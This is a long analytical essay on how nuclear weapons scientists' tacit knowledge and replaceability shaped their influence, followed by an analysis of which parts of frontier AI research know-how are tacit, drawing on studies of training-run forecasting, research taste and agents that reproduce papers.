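The weapons programme is no longer shrinking as it was in the 1990s. The Department of Energy (2025) reported about 65,500 contractor employees at its weapons laboratories, factories and other sites. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, gives about 59,000. The two figures may refer to different dates or count different people, so the gap does not necessarily mean that thousands have left. Little can be inferred about designers from either figure, because they are a tiny part of the total.

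There seems to be no public official count of the staff who worked on nuclear tests, but ages give a rough idea. Someone who was 30 when Divider took place is 64 in 2026. Designers who were 50 to 65 when the Commission reported are now about 77 to 92. Someone who finished TITANS at 30 in 1998 is now 58, so the first people trained without tests are about as old as the veterans who worried the Commission were when it reported.

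Long-term staffing plans are still weak. GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had asked its sites how much more they would need to spend on scientists, engineers and technicians over 20 years. The sites estimated $1.2 billion a year, more than the agency had expected to spend on staff, equipment and new buildings combined. Officials thought the figures were unreliable and had no plans to analyse them further, though the agency has since told GAO how it intends to do so.

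News about recruitment can also be misleading. *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026) reports that the NNSA plans to hire about 100 federal employees after earlier staff losses. These employees oversee the contractors that run the laboratories and employ the designers, so hiring them doesn't replace retiring designers.

The work has also changed. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, told Congress in April 2026 that it would no longer be only a scientific stewardship organisation, but one "focused on weapons production". Williams (2026) also announced that the agency had built the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early. It has five weapon modernisation programmes under way. Miller says that the laboratories are just starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested, and that their skill at making major changes has weakened through lack of use. New designers will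 therefore get more design practice than people did in the 1990s, but their designs still won't undergo nuclear tests.

GAO lists AI and machine learning among the methods the agency uses to model and assess weapons. Using AI to search the archives or coach trainees would be a different job, and if the laboratories do this, the details may well be classified. A good search system could find the retired scientist's notes in seconds, but only the ones he had time to write.

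### What nobody has tested

Every year the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command independently assess whether the country needs a nuclear test. So far they have always concluded that it does not. Before giving their opinions, the directors hear from their own designers, critics inside their laboratory and a team at the other design laboratory. Miller thinks the process is rigorous but says its conclusions are still expert judgment, not proof.

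Miller defended nuclear testing in a 1987 report, and five years later he told Congress that it would be imprudent to limit tests further until the laboratories had found ways to stop expertise from eroding. He then helped to create stockpile stewardship and ran Livermore from 2006. He now believes that the laboratories have found those ways. He said so in reply to Mark Schneider, who wants to resume testing and thinks that the laboratories have developed "vested interests" in stewardship. Miller's career does give him a reason to defend stewardship.

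He names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories, and asks whether the people judging the weapons understand how much they do not know. He also wants Congress to order a thorough outside review, because the last one was in 1999. A retired designer expressed the same worry to Gusterson in 1995, comparing an inexperienced designer with a computer code to a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgment is excellent.

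A few tests might not reduce designers' overconfidence. Miller expects they would probably work as planned and could make designers even more confident. He thinks a long programme of difficult designs, in which people were allowed to fail, would deal with the problem, but that such a programme is neither necessary nor worth the cost.

The nearest thing to such a programme may be Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that scientists use to study fusion. Its former director had predicted that it would reach ignition, the point where a fusion reaction gives out more energy than the laser puts in, by late 2012. That year the Department of Energy complained that the experiments were not reaching the energies that the codes predicted. The scientists achieved ignition in December 2022.

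Miller rightly counts this as a victory for the methods behind stewardship, but it also shows that capable people with excellent codes can be wrong for ten years. They discovered their mistake because they could keep running the experiment, which nobody can do with a complete nuclear weapon.

Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, replace another part of the old training. *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) describes how hundreds of people at Los Alamos and elsewhere spend years preparing for each series. Newcomers can again learn by working in a large team towards a deadline and a real result, although the result cannot show whether a whole weapon would work.

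The laboratories have therefore replaced most of the people and much of the apprenticeship. They have better codes than the test veterans had, and probably understand some of the physics better. But today's designers have not had to predict the result of a new nuclear test, so nobody knows whether they would notice a serious problem that the codes had missed. Nobody knows how well the laboratories could carry out a test, either. Wallace reports in *Nuclear Weapons Testing* that American experts thought a safe underground test would take 18 to 36 months to prepare, but the laboratories have not tried since 1992.

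The first designers to train without nuclear tests learned from people who had worked on them, but most people joining now will learn from designers who never did. If the veterans failed to pass on something important, their successors may not know it is missing, and the reviewers who check their work will increasingly have had the same training.

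## Did weapons scientists lose influence because they became replaceable?

By the 1960s the American government could replace almost any single weapons scientist, but that alone does not show that scientists lost influence as a result. If they did, threats to withhold work should have won fewer concessions once the government had substitutes, such as trained successors or a second laboratory. The claim would be weaker if such threats won little even when nobody else could do the work, or if scientists kept winning concessions long after substitutes appeared.

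At least three other explanations could account for a loss of influence.

| Explanation | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| Scientists became replaceable | Threats to stop work win less once the government has successors or a second laboratory |
| The wartime emergency ended | Influence falls after August 1945 and recovers in later crises |
| The state found other means of control | Influence falls when governments investigate scientists, withdraw clearances or change advisers |
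| Influence came from public authority | Scientists do best when the public admires them and they can speak openly, even if they have left weapons work |

In the earlier formula, replaceability raises *s* and shortens *T*, the end of an emergency lowers *v*, and state control raises *E*, the scientist's own loss from leaving. The formula does not include public authority.

No study seems to have measured weapons scientists' bargaining power directly, for example by counting what they demanded, threatened and got. Historians have described a handful of disputes, and several things were usually changing at once in each. These disputes suggest that replaceability weakened individual scientists but doesn't explain very well who won the big political arguments.

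### The campaign for civilian control

On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research. The War Department had drafted it, and many scientists feared that the army would stay in charge. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime programme, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, but many at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. A history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, adds that they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over.

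The objectors formed groups such as the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, whose activities Drueding (2004) describes in *THE NATURAL BUSINESS OF A SCIENTIST*. They wrote to Congress and talked to the press. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that put civilians in control. Groves opposed it, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that McMahon's first version represented the scientists' views. Congress made the bill stricter before Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The scientists got a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but not free exchange of information.

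The scientists won this much mostly without threatening to stop work. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some of them talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, which would have meant revealing what they knew rather than withholding it. Many were going back to universities anyway. Three of the physicists who would have been hardest to replace had accepted the bill that lost.

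The campaign also counts against the wartime explanation, because scientists had less success influencing policy during the war. In July 1945 about seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public, but it never reached him. A few months later the scientists had the same skills, but they had become famous and could argue in public. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of them as "men of limitless capacity".

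Public authority explains this episode best, although it may not have been enough by itself. Some legislators had their own objections to military control. The government also needed to recruit scientists in peacetime, and the fear that good ones would refuse to work under the army may have helped the campaign even if nobody organised a boycott.

### Refusing to build the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the work anyway on 31 January 1950, and several physicists whom Los Alamos badly wanted refused to help. Their refusal was the closest the American programme came to a strike by people who were hard to replace.

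*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the recruiting trouble. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, told Bradbury that he would not even discuss the new bomb, though he might change his mind if war broke out. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", according to a Los Alamos letter. Bradbury worried that Oppenheimer and Bethe were also discouraging others. He hoped that James Conant, the president of Harvard, might persuade the theorist Julian Schwinger to come, but Conant opposed the bomb too.

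In 1951 the physicist John Wheeler started a supporting project at Princeton so that theorists would not have to move to New Mexico. Wheeler told Feynman that joining it would let him make more difference than he could anywhere else in the country, but Feynman declined.

The refusals did not change the policy. In March 1950 Truman secretly approved preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew whether it would work. Bethe and eleven other prominent physicists had publicly asked the government to promise not to use it first, but they had not offered to work on it in return. They were refusing on principle more than bargaining, so their failure is weaker evidence about leverage than it seems.

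People at the time disagreed about whether the refusals delayed the bomb. Bethe, defending Oppenheimer in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said in 1954 that there had been no delay, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow. Teller, who testified against Oppenheimer at the same hearing, said the bomb could have been ready about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it moral support in 1945.

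The technical record mostly supports Bethe's account of the months after Truman's decision. By the autumn of 1950 the calculations looked unpromising and Teller had no new ideas. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising approach early in 1951, and Los Alamos tested it in November 1952. A few more first-rate theorists might have found the approach sooner, but nobody can know.

The scientists who had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb began to relent before the government found substitutes. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other holdouts agreed to consult, and Bethe joined the work once the new approach made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem likely too. Teller recalls on Web of Stories that Fermi told him "I will not work on it", but Galison and Bernstein report that Fermi later went to Los Alamos and helped with the calculations.

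A crisis may give scientists the most bargaining power when they least want to use it, which complicates the emergency explanation. Their work becomes more valuable to the government, which should give them more leverage, but many of them also become less willing to withhold that work.

State control affected scientists' advice more than their labour. When Fuchs's spying came to light in February 1950, Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, told the director of the FBI that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Schneir and Schneir, in *THE G-MEN AND THE H-BOMB*, argue that the FBI went on to silence the atomic scientists. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer and Conant as advisers in 1952, and the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. These measures hurt scientists who wanted to influence policy from inside the government, but gave it little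 power over Feynman, who wanted to stay out.

Oppenheimer's fall is poor evidence that weapons scientists lost influence because they became replaceable. His opponents wanted him out because they distrusted his advice, and they did not need a successor with the same skills. It probably helped them that other eminent scientists, including Teller, were ready to give the opposite advice.

### A second laboratory

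Teller got much more from the government than the refusers did. He thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and wanted a second laboratory to work on it. He spent only two weeks at Los Alamos between mid-October 1951 and mid-April 1952, which came close to withholding his labour. The AEC resisted his plan, but the Air Force supported it, and Livermore opened in September 1952.

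Teller's scarce skill does not explain very well why he won when he did. He had been hardest to replace in 1950, when the programme had no workable approach. By 1952 the new idea had been written down, and Los Alamos was preparing to test it with somebody else in charge. His absence had started to matter less by the time he won, and he probably won because he had found powerful allies.

The AEC also had a more practical reason to give way. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, describes how 54 people from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley planned and carried out a successful measuring experiment for a 1951 nuclear test. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, later testified that the chance to hire these "young imaginative fellows" had helped change his mind. Herbert York, who jointly led the experiment and became Livermore's first director, had finished his doctorate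 only in 1949. Lawrence thought that bright young people with reasonable support would do well even if their leaders weren't famous.

Livermore opened with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. By 1954 it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, although its first tests had been disappointing. This is good evidence that the government could do without particular eminent physicists. In 1950 Los Alamos had been trying to win over Bethe and Feynman, and a few years later Livermore was learning to design weapons with staff few outsiders had heard of. But Livermore opened too late to overcome physicists' refusals to work on the hydrogen bomb, since Los Alamos tested the first device only two months later.

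A second supplier weakens the first's bargaining power only when the two compete. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals for weapons projects, so if the government disliked one laboratory's proposal, it could ask the other. But they also shared some interests. Both depended on nuclear tests, so by founding Livermore the government had created a second large organisation with a reason to oppose a test ban.

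### Physicists who could not strike

Soviet physicists worked for a government that might shoot them, but they still benefited from being needed. In 1948 Stalin backed a campaign against genetics, and many geneticists lost their posts. Officials planned a conference for March 1949 that would probably have similarly condemned relativity and quantum mechanics, but they cancelled it.

The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that scientists reportedly warned Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, that they could not build a bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin then reportedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace, adding that "we can always shoot them later". The story is second-hand but plausible, because the first Soviet test was only five months away.

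If the story is roughly right, physicists won protection that geneticists did not get, and their scarce skill is a good explanation for the difference. That skill did not give them a say over policy, and it protected individual physicists less well than it protected the group. Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's management in 1945 and asked to leave the project. Stalin let him leave and did not have him arrested, but Kapitsa lost the institute he directed, and the project succeeded without him.

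Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to influence testing policy. He recalled in his memoirs that in July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note arguing against new tests, and that Khrushchev told him in front of the other guests to leave politics to the politicians. The tests resumed that September. In 1962 the two Soviet weapons laboratories planned to test very similar devices, and Sakharov tried but failed to stop the second test. In 1968 his essay calling for peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the authorities removed him from secret work.

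By then the Soviet Union had a tested hydrogen bomb and many trained designers, so it could do without Sakharov. His removal fits the replaceability and state-control explanations equally well. The earlier failures are harder to interpret because he kept designing weapons after he lost the argument in 1961, so Khrushchev never had to decide what Sakharov's work was worth to him.

Sakharov also had little public authority while he was a designer, because the work was secret. He became famous after losing access to it and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but the government still sent him into internal exile in 1980.

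### The price of bullying scientists

Coercing scientists may hurt a weapons program in ways rulers don't notice. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that states that violated their scientists' autonomy built bombs slowly or not at all. By autonomy he means that scientists have ample resources and control their own work. Good managers also win scientists' emotional commitment, often by appealing to national pride.

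His main cases are Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina. The Yugoslav leader Josip Broz Tito ordered his top scientists to build a bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, but much of the country's nuclear talent had emigrated. In China, although General Nie shielded the scientists, the programme did worse when Mao's faction was ahead in the Communist Party than when President Liu Shaoqi's was.

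Hymans's critics accept that management matters but doubt that he has explained enough. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) published three reviews of the book with his reply. In one, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet programme was the second most efficient in history, although the Soviet Union had the kind of personal rule that Hymans expected to cause trouble. Hymans's explanation was that Soviet leaders had respected the programme's autonomy. Fuhrmann thought this supported the argument about management but left it unclear why some autocrats respect scientists and others don't.

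Soviet physicists' autonomy may have come partly from their bargaining power, if Stalin gave them more freedom because he urgently needed them. That would make Hymans's finding harder to interpret, because a ruler who badly wants a bomb may both leave the scientists alone and give them more money.

Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, objected to Hymans's account of Iraq. He wrote that Saddam had mostly left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blamed Jafar's authoritarian management and Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry. He also thought there was more political interference in Mao's China, where the bomb project succeeded. Hymans replied that a country's institutions create strong tendencies but don't determine the outcome.

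Even if Hymans is right, scientists in the failed programmes he studied seldom gained from the harm done by bad management. Saddam lost time, but his frightened engineers still got no say in what they built. Kampani pointed out that political leaders often lack the expertise to judge their scientists, so a dictator who sees slow progress may blame sabotage or laziness and threaten them even more.

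### What the laboratories got from test bans

American laboratories did much better than individual scientists. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Teller testified against the treaty, while Bradbury supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, would support it only with four safeguards, including a vigorous underground test programme and modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists. President Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

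The laboratories benefited from this bargain without any designer having to threaten to resign, but the conditions formally came from the generals and admirals. The officers had leverage because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and their opposition might have cost Kennedy enough votes to defeat it. The laboratories carried out most of the country's nuclear tests after the treaty.

The weapons laboratories also won the argument against a complete ban on nuclear testing in the late 1980s, as Gusterson recounts in his Institute for Advanced Study essay. The United States already had two design laboratories, powerful computer codes and decades of records. If having more substitutes had reduced the laboratories' political influence, the effect should have been visible by then.

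Weapons scientists' position weakened when the Cold War ended and the government stopped needing new weapons. In 1992 Senator Mark Hatfield attached a pause in nuclear testing to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill reluctantly because it funded a particle accelerator he wanted in Texas. The law still allowed up to fifteen more tests, and in May 1993 the laboratory directors went to Washington to argue for them.

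Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, had also invited three physicists who favoured a ban. One was Kidder, the veteran Livermore designer. Another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, got a security clearance in a day so he could attend. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were at the meeting. Their accounts differ, but they all agreed that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they got the same resources as before. Gusterson traces stockpile stewardship to this offer.

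O'Leary could not have replaced the staff of three laboratories, but she could end their monopoly on advice by consulting other experts. Kidder in particular knew enough to question the directors' claims in front of her. This version of the replaceability explanation has little to do with codification, because the substitute was another expert's judgment.

The directors kept their funding even though they lost the tests, which suggests that they still had considerable bargaining power. The government wanted to keep its weapons and needed somebody credible to say that they worked. Some of the money may have had other purposes, such as winning Senate votes for a permanent ban. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* quotes John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, who told senators six years later that he was confident a "fully supported and sustained program" could maintain the deterrent without tests. The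 Senate still rejected the permanent ban that October.

### The diagnostic physicists

The laboratories' success did not help everyone who worked there. The order of events is fairly clear for the diagnostic physicists McNamara described. They became marginal when testing stopped. Some of the senior ones started trying to record their methods and unwritten knowledge only later, in the mid-1990s, because they thought the laboratory had lost interest in preserving their expertise.

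These records cannot have caused the physicists' original loss of influence, because that loss was part of the reason they were writing things down. In the formula, the value of their work, *v*, had fallen.

This resembles the emergency explanation, except that the emergency was the Cold War rather than the Second World War. It also shows why a laboratory's influence can differ from that of its experts. Los Alamos could offer the government a new programme based on computing and smaller experiments, but a physicist who had spent twenty years measuring underground explosions could not easily become a specialist in something else.

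### The directors' yearly judgment

The laboratories' influence now depends partly on a formal procedure. When President Clinton announced in 1995 that he would seek a complete test ban, he said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if an essential type of weapon could no longer be certified without testing. His secretaries of defense and energy would advise him on this each year after hearing from the laboratory directors. Congress later wrote this yearly assessment into law. The secretaries can comment on the directors' reports but must send the reports to the president unchanged.

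An individual designer has much less influence over this judgment, because the director can overrule any designer. A director who reported that a weapon needed a test would be much harder to ignore. The government could replace the director, but the president would already have the report, and Congress would want to know why the director had left.

Max Weber's account of authority moving from people to offices fits the weapons scientists well. Oppenheimer had influence partly because of who he was, and he lost it when the government turned against him. A modern laboratory director's judgment matters because of the position, even if hardly anyone outside the laboratory knows the director's name.

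Confidence in the weapons may be the only reason the directors never asked for a test. But a director also has a reason to avoid asking, because a request would suggest that decades of expensive work on stewardship had failed. It is easier to say that the weapons are fine for now and that staying confident in them next year will depend on funding.

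## Which parts of frontier AI know-how are tacit

Part of the weapons designers' leverage came from knowing things that their laboratories did not have in writing. AI researchers may have such knowledge too, but outsiders can't easily tell how much, because the leading AI companies also keep a lot of explicit knowledge secret. Someone who cannot copy a frontier model from published papers may lack a skill, or may only lack a file the company never released. The difference affects researchers' bargaining power, because those who resign take their skills with them but not the company's files.

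### Sixty kinds of work

"AI researcher" covers many different jobs. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists one task of computer research scientists as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is too vague to show what these researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running models, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping released models available to users.

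Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a list of tasks, splitting a task whenever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times. It also rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 to 5. The ratings are its staff's opinions, and a task can be hard to automate without depending on tacit knowledge. The list is more useful as a reminder that an engineer who can keep thousands of chips running may know little about choosing training data, so a company could stop depending on one kind of expert and still depend on the other.

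In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about their work for an hour each, including four who had worked on large models at frontier companies or in leading open-source projects. All eight expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could come up with hypotheses or interpret results. AI agents now write much of the leading companies' code, as Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste*, so these forecasts are mostly of historical interest.

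Their descriptions of the work are still useful. One said that much of it would never appear in a typical research paper, because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another said that writing faster programs for chips meant having to work out how the chips were designed. Eight people are too few to show how common such knowledge is, but few other public accounts are this detailed.

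### From training data to the next experiment

Zhang (2026) argues in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* that every stage of a social science project includes both codifiable and tacit work. Zhang's argument is conceptual and the paper does not test it, but the same seems to be true of building an AI model.

The first stage is gathering an enormous amount of text and deciding how much of it should be code, web pages, scientific papers and so on. Open projects publish their methods for filtering and comparing data. A company's own mix is secret but not tacit, because it can be written down as a list of sources and percentages. The tacit part is knowing what to change when the model does badly. One of Owen's interviewees described "tweaking the data mixture and seeing how things perform", which sounds like trial and error. A company can record the results, even if it can't record a researcher's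 hunch about what to try next.

Staff also have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. Trying every option at full size would cost far too much, so they test small models and extrapolate with a scaling law. A common form is

L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/W^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its size and W is the amount of training text. L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and W became. Anyone can look up the equation, but the values of L₀, p, q, α and β come from fitting it to finished runs, so a company can keep its own values secret. A researcher can't learn from the equation or the values when the extrapolation will fail. Another interviewee talked about new training methods that "haven't ever worked on small models, but now work". Somebody had to guess that they were worth trying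 again at a larger scale.

The main training run occupies a great many chips for a long time. Engineers "babysit" it, watching for broken hardware and for signs that the model has stopped learning properly. The knowledge built into monitoring software is explicit and a company's logs are secret, but the ability to tell a harmless fluctuation from the start of a failure may be tacit.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested something close to this ability. They collected 682 public training runs, showed language models the first 20 per cent of each, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 meant doing no better than assuming the last value shown would continue, and 1 meant a perfect forecast.

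On smooth error curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and a program that only extended the curve scored 0.62, so special insight could add little on these runs. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail. Perhaps nobody can predict such failures, or perhaps good engineers use clues that are not in the logs. Zhao and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

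After the first phase of training, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The algorithms are mostly public, but companies have good reason to hide their tasks and scoring rules. Interpreting these runs takes more knowledge of the experiment. The best language model scored 0.43 on them, while the best curve-extending program in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the language model's advantage came from reading the description and code. But all the runs were public, and experience with a much larger private run might matter more.

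Evaluation means choosing tests and deciding whether a better score is a real improvement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models tested, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The experts' method can be explained in one sentence, even though it looks like the kind of judgment that people call tacit.

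The last stage is deciding what to try next. This depends on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Owen's interviewees said that planning took them relatively little time but was extremely important to a project.

| Stage | Explicit | Usually secret | Probably tacit | Collins's kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering methods, open datasets | The company's sources and mix | Guessing which change will help | Relational | Owen |
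| Settings | Scaling laws | Values fitted to the company's runs | Knowing when small models mislead | Relational | Owen |
| Long training run | Monitoring software, open logs | Private logs and repair notes | Spotting a failing run early | Relational, perhaps somatic | Owen; Zhao and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms | Tasks and scoring rules | Reading noisy scores | Relational, perhaps somatic | Zhao and colleagues |
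| Evaluation | Public tests, statistics | Internal tests | Knowing when to doubt a good score | Mostly relational | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Choosing what to try next | Published results | Plans and failed experiments | Research taste | Relational and collective | Owen |

Sorting these skills into Collins's categories involves guesswork. No outsider seems to have studied a frontier training run as closely as Collins studied the laser builders, so the evidence for calling any of these skills tacit comes from a few interviews and from experiments with much smaller models.

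### Bodily skill and software records

Bodily skill hardly matters in frontier AI work. Data centres need technicians who can replace parts, but a company can hire more of them, just as Los Alamos could hire another crane operator. Reading a training curve at a glance is the best candidate for somatic knowledge, though it is a skill of the brain rather than the hands. Even this skill may be learnable from records. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on public training runs, and it matched the best large model on error curves, though not on reinforcement learning.

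Copying software also preserves details that nobody has noticed, whereas the circuit diagram for the laser in Collins's study left out one such detail, the short capacitor lead. A new employee at an AI company can rerun last year's experiment without knowing which of its thousand settings matter.

Someone who copies the files doesn't learn why their author chose those settings. One of Owen's interviewees thought researchers doing something new should write the code themselves, because "seeing all the decisions you have to make" helps them find the problem when something goes wrong. If so, someone who inherits a working program, or has an AI agent write one, may miss some of what they would have learned by writing it themselves.

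Good forecasts also depend on good records. On public runs by hobbyists and others who had logged few measurements, every forecasting method lost most of its skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on the smooth error curves and 0.31 on these sparsely logged runs. Showing the models related runs cut their forecasting errors on error curves by 39 per cent. A company that logs everything and keeps old runs searchable therefore probably depends less on the memory of whoever ran them.

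### Failed experiments

Researchers also know what didn't work. Suppose a company spends three months discovering that a promising method makes its models worse. Anybody on the team could explain this in half a page, but the company doesn't publish it because that would save a rival three months. This is closer to secret knowledge than to tacit knowledge, even if nobody has written it down.

Knowledge of failed experiments can be valuable. Kanke had AI agents propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, with a target result for each, and had other agents run them all. AI reviewers judged half of the soundly conducted experiments that missed their targets to be informative, mostly as evidence against the idea being tested.

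Interpreting a failure can take more skill than recording it. An interviewee asked Owen whether an AI agent's report that a new design failed would mean that the design doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. A negative result can also go out of date, as it did for the methods that began working only on larger models. A record that a method was tried in 2024 and failed is therefore less helpful than knowing why it failed and whether the reason still applies.

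Knowing which ideas failed may increase a researcher's value to a rival more than their bargaining power with their current employer, who already has the logs. A researcher who changes jobs can tell new colleagues in an afternoon which ideas to drop, if their contract allows it and they consider it ethical.

### Recovering what papers leave out

Machine-learning papers usually leave out many of the details needed to write a program that reproduces their methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built PaperRepro, an AI agent that reads a paper, tries to recover the missing knowledge and writes the program.

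The study borrows Collins's three terms but defines them by what the agent needs to fill in a detail. Knowledge is "relational" if the agent needs only the papers that the target paper cites and their code, "somatic" if it also has to run its own program and look at the errors and scores, and "collective" if it has to compare many similar papers and programs.

PaperRepro works through these in order. First, it ranks the cited papers by relevance and keeps the top few. It then decides what code it can reuse from them, what it must adapt and what it must write from scratch. In the two fields for which Li and colleagues give a breakdown, over 70 per cent of the first draft of the code came from earlier programs. Next, the agent runs the draft, compares the results with those in the paper and makes repairs. Finally, it draws on lessons from reproducing groups of related papers, keeping only those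 that recur often and improve results on a separate set of papers. In one example, these lessons began as simple engineering rules, then progressed to training tricks and later to ideas about how to design a method.

The test set was 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning, which deals with networks of linked items. They covered ten tasks. Another 191 papers served for learning the shared lessons and 30 for checking them. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the agent's program and the original authors' program:

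gap = |original score − copy's score| / larger of the two scores × 100

If the original scores 0.80 and the copy 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. A program that won't run has a gap of 100 per cent.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 per cent, ranging from 3.27 per cent on long-term forecasting to 25.44 per cent on anomaly detection. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, had an average gap of 34.72 per cent with the same underlying model, and a general coding agent had one of about 80 per cent. Experts who read the code gave PaperRepro an average score of 8.49 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce.

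| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation (%) | Gap, time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77 | 9.94 |
| Without analysing how to reuse cited code | 21.77 | 25.44 |
| Without lessons from groups of papers | 36.88 | 38.66 |
| Without choosing the most relevant papers | 44.33 | 47.66 |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.55 | 52.33 |

Li and colleagues interpret the last row as the loss of somatic knowledge. But a program that won't run counts as a total failure, so much of that loss may come from ordinary bugs. The definitions also limit what the study can show, because they exclude from tacit knowledge any detail the agent can't recover, however much help it gets. Cowan and colleagues similarly set aside knowledge that may be impossible to articulate.

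Nearly everything PaperRepro recovered was relational tacit knowledge by Collins's definitions. A standard way of preparing data is a convention that someone could have written down, and running a program until it works takes little of the bodily skill needed to balance on a bicycle. The study is still good evidence that, in these fields, much of what authors leave out of a paper is available in other people's public code, whereas the laser builders had to telephone a working laboratory for that sort of detail.

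This would be much harder for an outsider to do with frontier training. The programs in the study were cheap enough to run many times, and the agent had a published score to aim for. A company training its largest model yet can't afford many attempts and doesn't know exactly what score to expect. The most relevant earlier code belongs to its rivals, who don't publish it.

Somebody inside the company is in a better position than an outsider, because they have the old code, the logs and the results of related runs. So a rival may struggle to copy a frontier model even though the company that built it could replace most of the people involved.

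### Is research taste tacit?

A good researcher usually learns to recognize promising ideas through years of doing research, and may be unable to explain why one idea seems promising and another doesn't. Some of this judgment depends on a changing sense, shared among researchers, of which problems are interesting and what would count as a convincing answer. This shared sense is close to what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) follows Collins in attributing this kind of knowledge to communities.

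Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this view in *IdeaTaste*. They gave language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18 per cent of the human level at matching ideas. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into specific approaches. Matching is an imperfect test of taste, because a good proposal can differ from what everybody else did. But blinded expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, which is some reason to trust the test here.

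Experts don't fully agree with one another either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. Estimated agreement was 77 per cent, even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the organisers had kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The test measures whether a model shares these researchers' preferences, and they could be wrong about which projects would succeed.

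The opposing argument is that research taste is largely skill at predicting results. If so, it doesn't matter whether researchers can explain it, because others can record their predictions and check them.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would work better, using pairs whose results were already known. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. On 45 new pairs about language models, the system picked the better idea 64.4 per cent of the time. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, scored 48.9 per cent, about the same as chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60 per cent.

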